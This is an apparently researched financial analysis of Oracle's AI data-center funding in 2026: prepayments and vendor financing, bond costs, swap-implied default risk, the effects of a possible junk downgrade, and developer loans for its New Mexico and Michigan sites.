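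Oracle says the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by June. Most of it came with contracts signed since December 2025. Oracle signed the OpenAI contract earlier and received its first large prepayments only in the spring of 2026, so it probably still has to fund most of OpenAI's chips.

Prepayments give Oracle cash sooner, but the customer pays less later. Suppose a customer signs a five-year, $20 billion contract and pays $10 billion at the start to cover the chips. Oracle then collects $2 billion a year instead of $4 billion. If this year's customer contributions are all prepayments, Oracle will have received $25 to $30 billion in advance by May 2027. If it recognized that amount as revenue over five years, $5 to $6 billion of its revenue each year would bring in no new cash, just when Oracle expects its cash flow to recover.

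Vendor financing is debt in most ways that matter to a lender, because Oracle must pay for the equipment whether or not its own customer pays. Ehsan (2026), in *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, argued that vendor financing, prepayments and customer-owned hardware all shift obligations onto Oracle's partners. That is true of customer-owned hardware, but with vendor financing Oracle keeps the obligation, and the supplier takes on only the risk that Oracle won't pay.

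Oracle already uses short-term financing for equipment from the manufacturers that build most of its cloud hardware. Its cash flow statement lists this money under financing, alongside bonds and shares. The arrangement brought in $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026, and Oracle repaid a net $0.8 billion in the following quarter.

Oracle also publishes its "net cash outlay for capital expenditures", which subtracts both this supplier credit and the large prepayments. On that measure, it spent $18.0 billion in the August quarter instead of $28.5 billion. The lower figure fairly reflects the cash Oracle needed that quarter, but Oracle must still pay its suppliers later and deliver the computing power its customers have paid for.

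Longer-term vendor financing could still suit Oracle better than bonds. Oracle could repay it over the years in which the chips earn money, and a supplier that wants to keep selling chips has a reason to be flexible if a site opens late. It could also cost less than the 7% or more that Oracle paid on its November bonds. These advantages don't justify leaving it out of Oracle's leverage.

### The October 28 plan and the November 20 statement

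At its investor day on October 28, Oracle capped new market financing at $20 billion through fiscal 2030, split evenly between shares and debt. The cap excludes refinancing and the $20 billion of shares Oracle had already sold over the summer. Maxson, the chief financial officer, called the new financing "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". She said Oracle needed up to $20 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, so the plan allowed for the November sale.

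Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, when it plans to start funding its own growth. This requires capital spending to level off while revenue keeps growing. Oracle expects spending to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and it expects to recognize about half of its $664 billion in contracts as revenue within three years. Ehsan considered these contracts the strongest part of the plan and the financing the weakest.

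Oracle also aims to keep its debt, minus cash, below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029. This target is demanding only if Oracle counts leases or supplier credit as debt, in addition to borrowings. Its borrowings minus cash were $88 billion in August, about 2.4 times fiscal 2026 EBITDA with stock-based pay and restructuring costs added back.

On November 20, Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. It said its vendor financing was in place and that any further talks with suppliers were "just additional options". It also dismissed in advance any contrary media reports as "incorrect and wrong". According to the statement, Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained a recent model, was nearly complete, and racks of Nvidia's newest chips would arrive within weeks at the next large site, in Shackelford County.

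The statement answers whether Oracle can pay for the data centers it has promised OpenAI, but not whether OpenAI can pay Oracle. It also counts vendor financing as funding without giving the amount or terms, so Oracle could be fully funded and still take on much more debt.

### If OpenAI's payments slip by a year

Suppose OpenAI was due to pay Oracle $10 billion in fiscal 2027, $30 billion in fiscal 2028 and $60 billion in fiscal 2029. These figures are illustrative, but the last one matches the contract's yearly average and all three fit within Oracle's revenue plan. If OpenAI paid the first $10 billion on time but then fell a year behind, it would pay $10 billion in fiscal 2028 and $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Oracle would be $20 billion short in fiscal 2028 and another $30 billion short in fiscal 2029.

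The table starts from Oracle's cash at the end of August plus the $20 billion it raised in November. It uses S&P's forecasts of free cash flow for fiscal 2027 and 2028, Oracle's target of $30 billion for fiscal 2029, and dividends of $6 billion a year. It assumes that Oracle refinances its old debt and doesn't change its spending.

| Cash remaining | OpenAI pays on time | OpenAI is a year behind |
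|---|---|---|
| After the November sale | $57 billion | $57 billion |
| May 2027 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| May 2028 | -$15 billion | -$35 billion |
| May 2029 | $9 billion | -$41 billion |

A negative figure is money Oracle would have to find elsewhere. Even if OpenAI pays on time, Oracle would need about $15 billion by May 2028, plus whatever cash it wants to keep in reserve. Vendor financing could cover that, and Oracle also has a $10 billion bank credit line, unused as of May. If OpenAI fell a year behind, Oracle would need roughly $41 billion by May 2029, before interest on the extra borrowing. Raising that much would be hard without breaking October's limit or relying heavily on suppliers.

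The effect on leverage depends on why payments are late. If OpenAI used the computing power but paid late, Oracle could still record the revenue as long as it expected to collect it. But if OpenAI started using the capacity a year late, Oracle would lose that year's revenue while still paying rent. The next table extends the earlier reconstruction of S&P's leverage measure to fiscal 2028, using S&P's revenue forecast of $144 billion and fiscal 2026's margin on that measure, about 56%. Debt includes leases that have begun and is net of cash.

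| Fiscal 2028 | Debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays on time | $306 billion | $80 billion | 3.8x |
| OpenAI uses the capacity but pays late | $326 billion | $80 billion | 4.1x |
| OpenAI starts using the capacity late | $326 billion | $60 billion | 5.4x |

If payments were late but nothing else changed, leverage would stay under S&P's limit of 4.5x, but a late start would push it far above that. In both cases, free cash flow in fiscal 2029 would be about zero instead of $30 billion. S&P has said it could downgrade Oracle if it no longer expected free cash flow to turn positive by then.

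With enough warning, Oracle could reduce the shortfall by delaying some chip purchases, since it buys chips only shortly before a site opens. Postponing $20 billion of them, less than a quarter of this year's planned capital spending, would cover the whole shortfall in fiscal 2028, but it would also delay the revenue from those chips. Oracle could also offer the space to other customers, since it says that demand still exceeds supply. That would work well if only OpenAI were in trouble, but if OpenAI fell behind because investors had lost interest in AI, other AI developers would probably be short of money too.

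## What Oracle has paid to borrow since 2025

If OpenAI's payments were delayed by a year, Oracle would have to find roughly $41 billion elsewhere, and borrowing has become much more expensive. Oracle paid 4.550% in February 2026 on notes due in 2029, and 7.000% in November on notes also due in 2029.

### The three bond sales

| | September 2025 | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
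| Bonds sold | $18 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| S&P's rating at the time | BBB, negative | BBB, negative | BBB-, stable |
| Spread on the ten-year note, in basis points | About 95 to 115 (estimate) | 145 | Roughly 275 to 375 (estimate) |

The September estimate comes from *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026), a blog post by the bond fund manager TwentyFour Asset Management. Oracle's existing ten-year bonds traded at a spread of about 175 basis points just before the February plan. By then, spreads on its September bonds had risen 60 to 80 basis points since Oracle sold them.

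That drift lost the buyers roughly 5% in four months, because a ten-year bond loses about 7.5% of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point. They had placed $90 billion of orders for the $18 billion of bonds sold in September. Orders for the February bonds peaked at a record $129 billion, but buyers often ask for more than they expect to get. September's sale also suggests that large orders are a poor guide to how the bonds will trade later.

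In November, Oracle (2026) announced the prices of its bonds and shares together. EconoTimes listed five series of notes, which raised about $10 billion after costs, so they sold for close to their face value. Their interest rates are therefore a good guide to the yields buyers demanded.

### What the higher rates cost

Four of the five November series mature in the same years as notes that Oracle sold in February. The fifth matures in 2037, and its closest match is February's ten-year note, which matures in 2036.

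| Due | February rate | November rate | Sold in November | Yearly interest | At February's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4.550% | 7.000% | $2.0 billion | $140 million | $91 million |
| 2031 | 4.950% | 7.450% | $1.75 billion | $130 million | $87 million |
| 2033 | 5.350% | 7.850% | $2.25 billion | $177 million | $120 million |
| 2036 / 2037 | 5.7% | 8.000% | $2.5 billion | $200 million | $143 million |
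| 2046 | 6.550% | 8.650% | $1.5 billion | $130 million | $98 million |
| Total | | | $10 billion | $777 million | $539 million |

The nine-month wait costs Oracle about $238 million a year, or around $2 billion over the life of the notes. The annual cost is 0.8% of the roughly $30 billion of EBITDA that Oracle earned in fiscal 2026, and it adds around 4% to an interest bill that was already $1.4 billion a quarter.

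Oracle can easily afford the November notes, but the higher rates matter more if it has to keep borrowing. Chalfin and Pugh expected it to sell at least $15 billion of bonds a year, including those that replace old ones. After four years of borrowing that much at November's rates instead of February's, its annual interest would be about $1.4 billion higher. If Oracle borrowed the whole $41 billion it might be short if OpenAI pays late, the interest would be about $3.2 billion a year at November's rates, compared with $2.2 billion at February's.

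With $129 billion of orders in February, Oracle could presumably have sold another $10 billion of bonds. But buyers liked the February deal partly because Oracle had said it would sell no more bonds that year. A $35 billion sale would probably have cost more per dollar borrowed, and Oracle would have paid interest for nine months on money it may not have needed yet.

### Treasury yields and Oracle's own spread

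Oracle's borrowing costs can rise even if lenders' view of its credit hasn't changed. Lenders could buy Treasury bonds instead, so when Treasury yields rise, every company has to pay more to borrow.

February's ten-year note yielded about 5.7%, made up of a Treasury yield of about 4.25% and a spread of 1.45 percentage points. The closest November note pays 8%, which is 2.3 points more. The whole increase would be due to Treasury yields only if the ten-year Treasury yield had reached 6.55%. If it had risen by one point, to 5.25%, Oracle's spread would have been 2.75 points, nearly double February's, and if it had not changed, the spread would have been 3.75 points. The table's November estimate covers the range between those two cases.

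Credit default swap prices help to estimate how much of the 2.5-point increase came from Oracle's spread, because a swap covers only the risk of default. On December 4, Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% and five-year swaps on its debt cost 3.85% a year, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. The difference, about 4.6%, roughly approximates the five-year Treasury yield. If that yield was the same a month earlier, the November note due in 2031 had a spread of around 2.85 points. The spread on its February counterpart was probably below the ten-year note's 1.45 points, since shorter notes usually have smaller spreads. At least 1.4 points of the increase would then be due to Oracle's spread, and the rest to Treasuries.

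This is only an estimate, because swap prices and bond spreads can differ. TwentyFour Asset Management expected traders to keep using Oracle's swaps to bet on OpenAI's success or failure. If that made the swaps more expensive than the bonds' risk justified, Treasury yields account for more of the increase than estimated. But Oracle's spread would be a minor part of the increase only if the gap between the two markets were large.

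Rates also rose more on short notes than on the longest ones. The gap between the notes due in 2029 and those due in 2046 narrowed from 2 percentage points in February to 1.65 in November. A change in the Treasury yield curve could have caused this, or lenders may have begun to worry about the next few years, when Oracle's cash is tightest, as well as about the distant future.

### Why bondholders liked the February plan

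The February announcement lowered Oracle's borrowing costs almost at once. Spreads on its existing bonds fell by around 30 basis points across maturities, which TwentyFour Asset Management called a rare move for a company about to sell so many more bonds. On $25 billion of bonds, 30 basis points saves $75 million a year. The average spread for companies rated BBB, as Oracle was, was then about 95 basis points, and Oracle's spread fell from 80 basis points above that average to 50 above it.

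TwentyFour attributed the earlier weakness mostly to uncertainty about how many more bonds Oracle would sell, which had led investors to demand extra yield. A single sale with a stated size removed much of that uncertainty. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America analysts Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee made a similar point about the whole market, telling clients that this "transparency on the timing and the amount of Oracle supply" was helpful.

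Oracle's stock closed 2.5% lower on Monday, February 2, Axios reported. Some of the fall may have been unrelated to the $50 billion plan, because The Wall Street Journal had reported over the weekend that Nvidia might back away from investing $100 billion in OpenAI. Oracle responded that it was "highly confident" in OpenAI's ability to raise funds and meet its commitments.

Oracle's shares and bonds moved in opposite directions again on June 11. The shares tumbled and the bonds rallied after the company told investors that it didn't expect to issue more debt in the calendar year. Mutua (2026), in *Oracle Bonds Rally as It Signals Disciplined Funding Outlook*, reported that the spread on a bond due in 2041 narrowed by 15 basis points, to 200, and the spread on one due in 2052 narrowed by 12, to 209.

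Bond investors had twice rewarded Oracle for saying it would not borrow more, but it borrowed again in November. On November 20, Oracle called that borrowing its "final capital raise." The statement did not reassure investors as the earlier ones had, and the price of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record within five days.

Spinel Capital, in the investment newsletter *What the Bond Market Knows*, gave another explanation for why the February relief faded. It argued that the plan settled when Oracle would get its cash but did nothing about its dependence on OpenAI. The timing favors this view, because Oracle's swaps reached a new record by April even though it had sold no more bonds and still said it would not. Bond supply may well have been the main worry in January, but it doesn't easily explain the April record.

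### The price of insuring Oracle's debt

A swap price implies a rough probability of default. Suppose a buyer pays 3.85% a year to insure Oracle's bonds, and bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, the usual assumption. The seller would pay out the other 60%. The price equals the seller's expected annual payout if the chance of default in any one year is 3.85 divided by 60, or about 6.4%. The chance of five years without a default is then 0.936 to the fifth power, or about 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of default.

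| Date | Five-year swap price, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 108 | 9% |
| December 11, 2025 | 139 | 11% |
| April 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| August 2026 | 215 | 17% |
| November 25, 2026 | 356 to 377 | 26% to 28% |
| December 4, 2026 | 385 | 28% |

The figures for November 2025 and April come from Spinel Capital, and Ranganathan reported the August figure. For November 25, Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gave 356 basis points, while Scott (2026), in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle ... As Junk*, gave 377. Swaps trade privately between banks and funds, so sources often differ by this much, and the two reports may also reflect different hours of trading.

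The probabilities are almost certainly too high as forecasts, because sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk, and more when many buyers need protection at once. Likely buyers include banks and funds that hold Oracle's bonds or finance its data centers, and anyone who wants to bet against AI without selling shares. The table is more useful for showing how the price changed, and by that measure investors' fear of default roughly tripled in a year.

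In late November the prices of swaps on SpaceX and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, also hit records. Scott put SpaceX at 296 basis points and CoreWeave at 1,314, and cited IFR's view that the prices for Oracle and SpaceX implied junk ratings. SpaceX had $93.5 billion in cash and had just reported a quarterly profit of $4.4 billion. Its swaps rose even so, which suggests that part of Oracle's increase reflected a general loss of confidence in AI spending.

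### How much the July downgrade added

Oracle's stock fell nearly 6% on July 9 in response to S&P's downgrade. The Next Web reported that Oracle's ten-year bonds yielded about 6.5%, well above the average for BBB companies and closer to the range for BB, the highest grade of junk. George Catrambone, head of fixed income at the fund manager DWS Americas, attributed this to doubt about whether AI revenue would justify the debt.

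But well before July, investors were already treating Oracle as a weaker borrower than its rating implied. Its bonds traded like junk bonds in January, and the swaps hit their record in April, three months before S&P acted. S&P's reasons, mainly heavier spending and a riskier mix of businesses, were also visible in Oracle's June results.

The swap price rose 277 basis points between November 2025 and December 2026. About 90 of those came by April, before the downgrade. Only 17 came between April and August, the period that includes the downgrade, and the other 170 came after August. Given the rally in June, the swaps may have been cheaper just before the downgrade than at their April record, in which case the 17 understates the immediate effect.

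Oracle's ten-year yield rose from about 5.7% in February to about 6.5% just after the downgrade, and in November Oracle paid 8% on a note with only a slightly longer maturity. Even if the downgrade caused all of the first increase, about 0.8 percentage points, it would explain only about a third of the total, or $80 million a year on $10 billion of bonds. It almost certainly caused much less, since the April record and any change in Treasury yields came in the same months.

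Oracle's size as a borrower also makes it harder to compare with other companies of the same rating. In July it had $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of US corporate debt, more than any other non-financial company except Amazon. A fund that already owns many Oracle bonds may ask for extra yield to buy more, whatever their rating.

The downgrade could still have had a delayed effect. With only one notch left at S&P, every piece of bad news raises the chance of a downgrade to junk and the forced selling that might follow. A lender in November had reason to charge for that risk, and comparing prices around July 9 would not reveal the added charge.

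Even so, the largest recent market moves have followed news about Oracle's customers and its need for cash. On December 4, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%, Oracle's shares fell 7.8% and its swaps rose 21 basis points, BriefTea reported. The rise in swaps was larger than the whole change between April and August. The 7.450% notes due in 2031 yielded 8.47% that day, so an investor who had bought them a month earlier would have lost about 4% of the price.

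## What losing investment grade would do to Oracle's funding and data centers

Oracle already pays interest rates typical of junk-rated companies, so a downgrade to junk might not raise its borrowing costs very much. The greater danger is that some lenders can't hold junk debt, whatever the interest rate. That affects both Oracle's own bonds and the loans developers take out to build its data centers.

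### Which downgrades would count

Many bond funds follow an index, and each index provider has a fixed rule for combining the agencies' ratings. Bloomberg uses the middle rating of the three. ICE, which runs a rival set of indexes, averages them and rounds to the nearest notch. Starting from the ratings expected for Oracle's November notes, as listed in 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026), the two rules give these results:

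| Case | Moody's | S&P | Fitch | Bloomberg's middle rating | ICE's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Baa2 | BBB- | BBB | BBB | BBB |
| S&P cuts one notch | Baa2 | BB+ | BBB | BBB | BBB- |
| All three cut one notch | Baa3 | BB+ | BBB- | BBB- | BBB- |
| S&P cuts one notch, Moody's two | Ba1 | BB+ | BBB | BB+ (junk) | BBB- |
| The same, and Fitch cuts one | Ba1 | BB+ | BBB- | BB+ (junk) | BB+ (junk) |

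S&P could therefore cut Oracle to junk without removing its bonds from either set of indexes. Bloomberg's indexes would drop the bonds only if a second agency rated Oracle junk, and Moody's and Fitch would each have to cut their ratings by two notches to do that. ICE's indexes would drop them only after at least four notches of cuts in total.

Moody's cut the carmaker Ford to junk in September 2019, but Ford's bonds stayed in Bloomberg's investment-grade index until S&P did the same in March 2020. Oracle might have a similar gap between its first cut to junk and its removal from the index if its credit weakened slowly, since agencies then tend to cut one notch at a time, but a default by OpenAI could bring several cuts within weeks.

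Some funds have stricter rules, such as requiring investment grade from every agency, so even a cut by S&P alone would cause some selling. In August, Ranganathan quoted Morgan Stanley's Tyler as calling the risk of Oracle becoming a fallen angel "not immediate" but medium-term.

### Who would sell and who could buy

Funds that track an investment-grade index would sell Oracle's bonds around the end of the month in which Oracle left the index. Some actively managed funds must sell within a set period, while others may keep a small share of their money in junk bonds. Insurers can usually keep the bonds, but US regulators require them to hold more capital against junk.

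The Next Web counted $117 billion of Oracle bonds in Bloomberg's index in July, which matches the total in Oracle's annual report for fixed-rate notes with more than a year left. Adding November's $10 billion and removing the notes due in November 2027, which now have less than a year left, brings the figure to about $125 billion.

The US junk bond market is worth roughly $1.5 trillion. If Oracle lost investment grade, its bonds, measured at face value, would make up nearly 8% of the enlarged market. Ford had about $36 billion of bonds when it lost investment grade, less than a third of Oracle's total.

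Many junk funds follow versions of the index that limit any one company to 2%. If every junk investor bought Oracle up to that limit, they would hold about $32 billion of its bonds, or a quarter of the total. That might be enough to absorb the selling if most current owners could keep their bonds. If half had to sell, about $30 billion of bonds would need buyers willing to hold unusually large positions in one company, and those buyers would want a discount.

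Studies of bonds that lost investment grade disagree about how much forced selling lowers prices. *Regulatory Pressure and Fire Sales in the Corporate Bond Market* (Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad, 2011) found that the US insurers under the most regulatory pressure were the most likely to sell downgraded bonds, and that the bonds most exposed to such selling fell in price and later recovered. The falls were larger when insurers as a group were in distress and other buyers were short of capital. *Fallen Angels and Price Pressure* (Ambrose, Cai and Helwege, 2012) found little sign that forced selling lowered prices after accounting for the bad news behind the downgrades.

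The first study is the better guide to Oracle, because the company has so much debt that a shortage of buyers is more likely. But some of the fall in price has already happened. At the end of May, Oracle's long-term borrowings had a market value of $114.4 billion against a face value of $128.1 billion, or 89 cents on the dollar. Part of that discount comes from old notes with low interest rates, which lose value when market rates rise. Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents by late September.

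When the price of existing bonds falls, their owners lose money. Oracle is hurt only if it has to sell new bonds before prices recover, so the length of the slump matters more to it than the depth. Ford borrowed $8 billion within a month of S&P's downgrade, at 8.5% to 9.625%, and regained investment grade in 2023. The Federal Reserve had helped by promising, shortly before the sale, to buy the bonds of companies that had just lost investment grade in the pandemic. Oracle can't count on similar help if its trouble is confined to AI.

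### Commercial paper

Commercial paper is unsecured debt that companies sell to investors for a few days to several months, and it is rated on its own scale. In July S&P lowered Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3, while Moody's kept its equivalent of A-2, P-2. Many buyers want at least A-2 and P-2, and very few buy paper rated A-3. Oracle has therefore probably lost access to much of this market already, even though it is still investment grade. A further cut by S&P would normally take the short-term rating to B, which would shut Oracle out of most of the rest.

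Oracle can manage without commercial paper. Its program allows up to $10 billion, but it had only $1.5 billion outstanding in May, at an average rate of 4.35%. Repaying that would have used about 5% of the $31.9 billion it held in cash and securities.

If Oracle lost its investment-grade rating, it would mainly lose access to commercial paper, a cheap reserve of funding. On March 6, it raised its commercial paper limit to $10 billion and signed a bank credit line for the same amount. Companies usually keep such a line to repay their paper if nobody will buy more. The two together therefore provide closer to $10 billion of emergency money than $20 billion. The credit line runs until March 2031, so Oracle would still have it after losing access to commercial paper.

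### What Oracle's contracts tie to its rating

A downgrade is most dangerous when it lets lenders demand early repayment. Oracle's annual report describes no loan that falls due because of a downgrade, but the rating affects what its banks charge.

| Debt | Amount in May 2026 | What the rating changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loan due August 2027 | $5.1 billion | The margin over a benchmark rate, from 1.125 to 1.625 percentage points |
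| Bank credit line | $10 billion, unused | The margin over the same benchmark, from 0.875 to 1.5 points |

Oracle was paying a margin of 1.35 percentage points on the loan in May, so falling to the worst rating would add about $14 million a year in interest. If it drew the whole credit line, it would pay $62.5 million a year more at the highest margin than at the lowest. Both amounts are small for a company of Oracle's size.

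The credit line also requires Oracle's EBITDA to be at least three times its net interest expense at the end of each quarter. If it isn't, the banks can cancel the line and demand repayment of anything drawn. The ratio was about 7.8 on fiscal 2026 figures, using plain EBITDA. With interest of $6.4 billion a year after the November sale, EBITDA would have to fall to about $19 billion before Oracle failed the test, so Oracle could be rated junk for years without coming close to failing it.

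Bondholders have less protection than the banks. Oracle's *Prospectus Supplement* for a $7.75 billion sale in January 2025 warns that noteholders have "no recourse" if an agency lowers or withdraws a rating. All of those notes except one small floating-rate series pay a fixed rate, and the summary of their terms lists no increase after a downgrade. The agreement governing the notes contains no financial tests. If Oracle's other notes have similar terms, a downgrade would not change the interest on its existing bonds.

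Oracle would pay more interest only as it replaced old debt. It has $7.75 billion of fixed-rate bonds maturing between April 2027 and May 2028, on which it pays about $232 million a year in interest. Replacing them at 8% would raise that to $620 million a year, and at 9%, as an example of a junk rate, to about $698 million. Most of the increase would come from the rise in rates that has already happened.

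Oracle could also offer lenders collateral, as many companies with junk ratings do. Its bond agreement restricts this only loosely, with large exceptions for the parent company and no limit on its subsidiaries. At the end of May, Oracle had about $100 billion of property and equipment after depreciation, much of it servers and networking gear. Borrowing against the chips in those servers could raise a lot of money when unsecured bonds were hard to sell. But the new lenders would have first claim on the chips, which would leave existing bondholders worse off and could lower the ratings on their bonds.

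The effect of a downgrade on Oracle's commercial contracts is harder to judge. Oracle warns in its annual report that a downgrade could force it to post more collateral or letters of credit, make it ineligible to serve certain customers, and affect the terms or availability of data-center leases, but it gives no amounts. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its client doesn't, and banks often count it against the client's credit line. If landlords demanded letters covering six months' rent on the leases that had not begun by May, Oracle would need about $7.5 billion of them, equal to three-quarters of its credit line. Landlords could ask for them just when Oracle needed the line for cash.

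### How Oracle's credit reaches a developer's loan

The developers that build Oracle's rented data centers borrow much of the cost from banks. A half-built data center is poor collateral, so the banks rely mainly on Oracle's promise to pay rent for 15 years or more. Once the building opens and the rent starts, the developer typically replaces the construction loan with long-term debt.

Oracle's rating affects both the construction loans and the long-term debt that replaces them. A lender to the developer takes on Oracle's credit risk, plus the risk that the site never opens. If Oracle were junk, the long-term debt would probably be junk too, and the construction lenders would have to worry about who would buy it. JPMorgan expects the investment-grade market to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centers over five years, and junk bonds and loans only about $350 billion, according to 高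 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*. Oracle's developers would then be borrowing from a market about a sixth the size.

Reported loans for Oracle sites total at least $70 billion: $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin, $18 billion for New Mexico and $14 billion for Michigan. That equals JPMorgan's full-year forecast for the junk market, not counting anything Oracle itself would need to borrow there.

### New Mexico

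The $18 billion loan is for Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in Doña Ana County that is central to Oracle's contract with OpenAI. About 20 banks made the loan in late 2025, and the investment firm Blue Owl put in several billion dollars of equity. The banks planned to sell much of the debt to other investors. 钛媒体's *甲骨文180亿美元数据中心债务因地方反对而承压* reports that on September 18, banks including Santander and Jefferies were privately quoting the debt at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, or $16.0 to $16.4 billion for the whole loan. Healthy loans trade close to face value.

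Suppose the loan pays 6.5% and has four years left. An investor who buys it at 90 cents on the dollar earns about 9.6% a year if the developer repays in full, so that investor has little reason to lend to a similar new project at 6.5%. On $18 billion, the higher rate would add about $560 million a year to the developer's interest. If the rent weren't yet fixed, the developer would try to pass that cost on to Oracle. Otherwise, it would have to absorb the cost or might be unable to build.

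The discount reflects risks to the project as well as Oracle's credit. Local residents have fought the project since at least 2025, and over the summer the state land commissioner rejected part of its plans, which caused delays. Oracle then sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a clause covering events outside a company's control. Oracle reserved the right to delay its payments but did not cancel the lease, and it said the project was still on schedule. The banks had quoted the loan near 90 cents on the dollar before news of the notice came out on September 24.

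A site without these problems should be cheaper to finance. But the news also widened spreads on bonds for other data centers that Oracle is to rent, and Peck reported that the spreads had only partly recovered by the end of the day. Investors evidently thought Oracle might treat other landlords the same way.

Johnathan Owen, a portfolio manager at TwentyFour Asset Management, sympathized with Oracle, saying a company wouldn't want to pay rent on a project that doesn't exist yet and earns it nothing. The notice was mildly good news for Oracle's bondholders because it showed that the company has some power to postpone rent. But that power makes Oracle's promise to pay rent less valuable to the banks that lent against it. Delaying more rent to protect its cash will raise borrowing costs for Oracle's next landlord.

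The banks' failure to sell the loan could slow Oracle's building program even without a further downgrade. 高, citing the Financial Times, reported that the banks were left with more Oracle-related debt than they intended to keep. Banks limit how much they lend against any one company's credit, so each unsold loan leaves less room to lend for the next site. Oracle's annual report lists such limits as a factor that could raise its borrowing costs or restrict its access to debt. *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that in early November an unidentified seller was still trying to find buyers for $500 million of data-center loans, including a slice related to a site covered by Oracle's force majeure notice.

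### Michigan

The link to Oracle's rating is more direct in Michigan, where RD Michigan Property Owner issued $14 billion of debt to build a data-center campus. Ranganathan reported that this funding is explicitly tied to Oracle's rating but did not give the terms. Clauses that tie debt to a rating commonly raise the interest rate or make the borrower set aside more cash after a downgrade. Either would cost the developer money even if Oracle kept paying its rent on time.

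Projects have sometimes gone ahead despite lenders' doubts about Oracle. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had backed out of funding a $10 billion Oracle data center in Michigan, meant for OpenAI, because of concern about Oracle's debt and spending. Blue Owl said Oracle's debt had nothing to do with its decision, and its investment in New Mexico gives that denial some support. Other investors later financed the Michigan campus, but all three agencies rated Oracle investment grade at the time, so the episode doesn't show whether a junk-rated Oracle could replace a lender as easily.

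### Whether construction could continue

Construction could continue if Oracle lost investment grade, because Oracle has already raised most of the money it needs and customers are prepaying for or supplying much of the hardware. Oracle says in its annual report that its resources will cover its needs for at least twelve months and that it can change the timing of some spending. David Brown, a senior portfolio manager at Neuberger Berman, which holds Oracle's bonds, expects Oracle to stay investment grade because it is committed to those ratings and will manage its debts accordingly.

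In a hard case, Oracle would lose investment grade in mid-2027 and be unable to sell bonds or shares for a year. S&P's forecasts imply that it would have about $16 billion left by then. Oracle can extend the bank loan due in August 2027 by up to two years without the lenders' consent, which would remove about $4.5 billion from the $10.1 billion of debt due in fiscal 2028.

| Fiscal 2028, with no new bonds or shares | Dividend paid | Common dividend suspended |
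|---|---|---|
| Cash in May 2027 | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Bank credit line, fully drawn | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Cash deficit in S&P's forecast | -$25 billion | -$25 billion |
| Dividends | -$6 billion | About zero |
| Debt due, with the bank loan extended | -$6 billion | -$6 billion |
| Shortfall | -$11 billion | -$5 billion |

Oracle could close a $5 billion gap by delaying some chip purchases or borrowing against chips it owns. It would still need some cash in reserve, and letters of credit could use part of the bank line. But on these figures, a year without access to the markets would slow Oracle's spending, not stop it.

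That supports the optimists on Oracle's own bills. Their argument is weaker for the buildings, because developers have to raise that money, while Oracle's cash and its customers' prepayments mostly pay for chips. The $164 billion value of Oracle's future leases is more than twice the $70 billion of reported loans. Other loans may have gone unreported, but some developers probably still need to borrow more, especially for sites due to open in fiscal 2029.

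A downgrade would affect sites differently depending on how far along they are. Banks that have already paid for most of a building have a strong reason to finish it, because they recover little if it never opens. A site with a signed lease but no loan is at much greater risk. Oracle could rescue a few of these by guaranteeing the developer's debt, as it did with the $3.3 billion loan to one landlord, but its guarantee would be worth less once it was rated junk, and would add to the obligations that rating agencies count against it.

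The optimists' case also depends on the cause of the downgrade. If late construction caused it, customers would still want the capacity and might prepay for more. If it happened because OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would lose revenue just as its developers lost lenders. OpenAI forecasts that it will spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in from 2026 to 2030, when these sites are due to open, according to the Financial Times.

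Whatever their cause, delays to new data centers would make it harder for Oracle to regain an investment-grade rating, because it needs the EBITDA from those sites to reduce its leverage.
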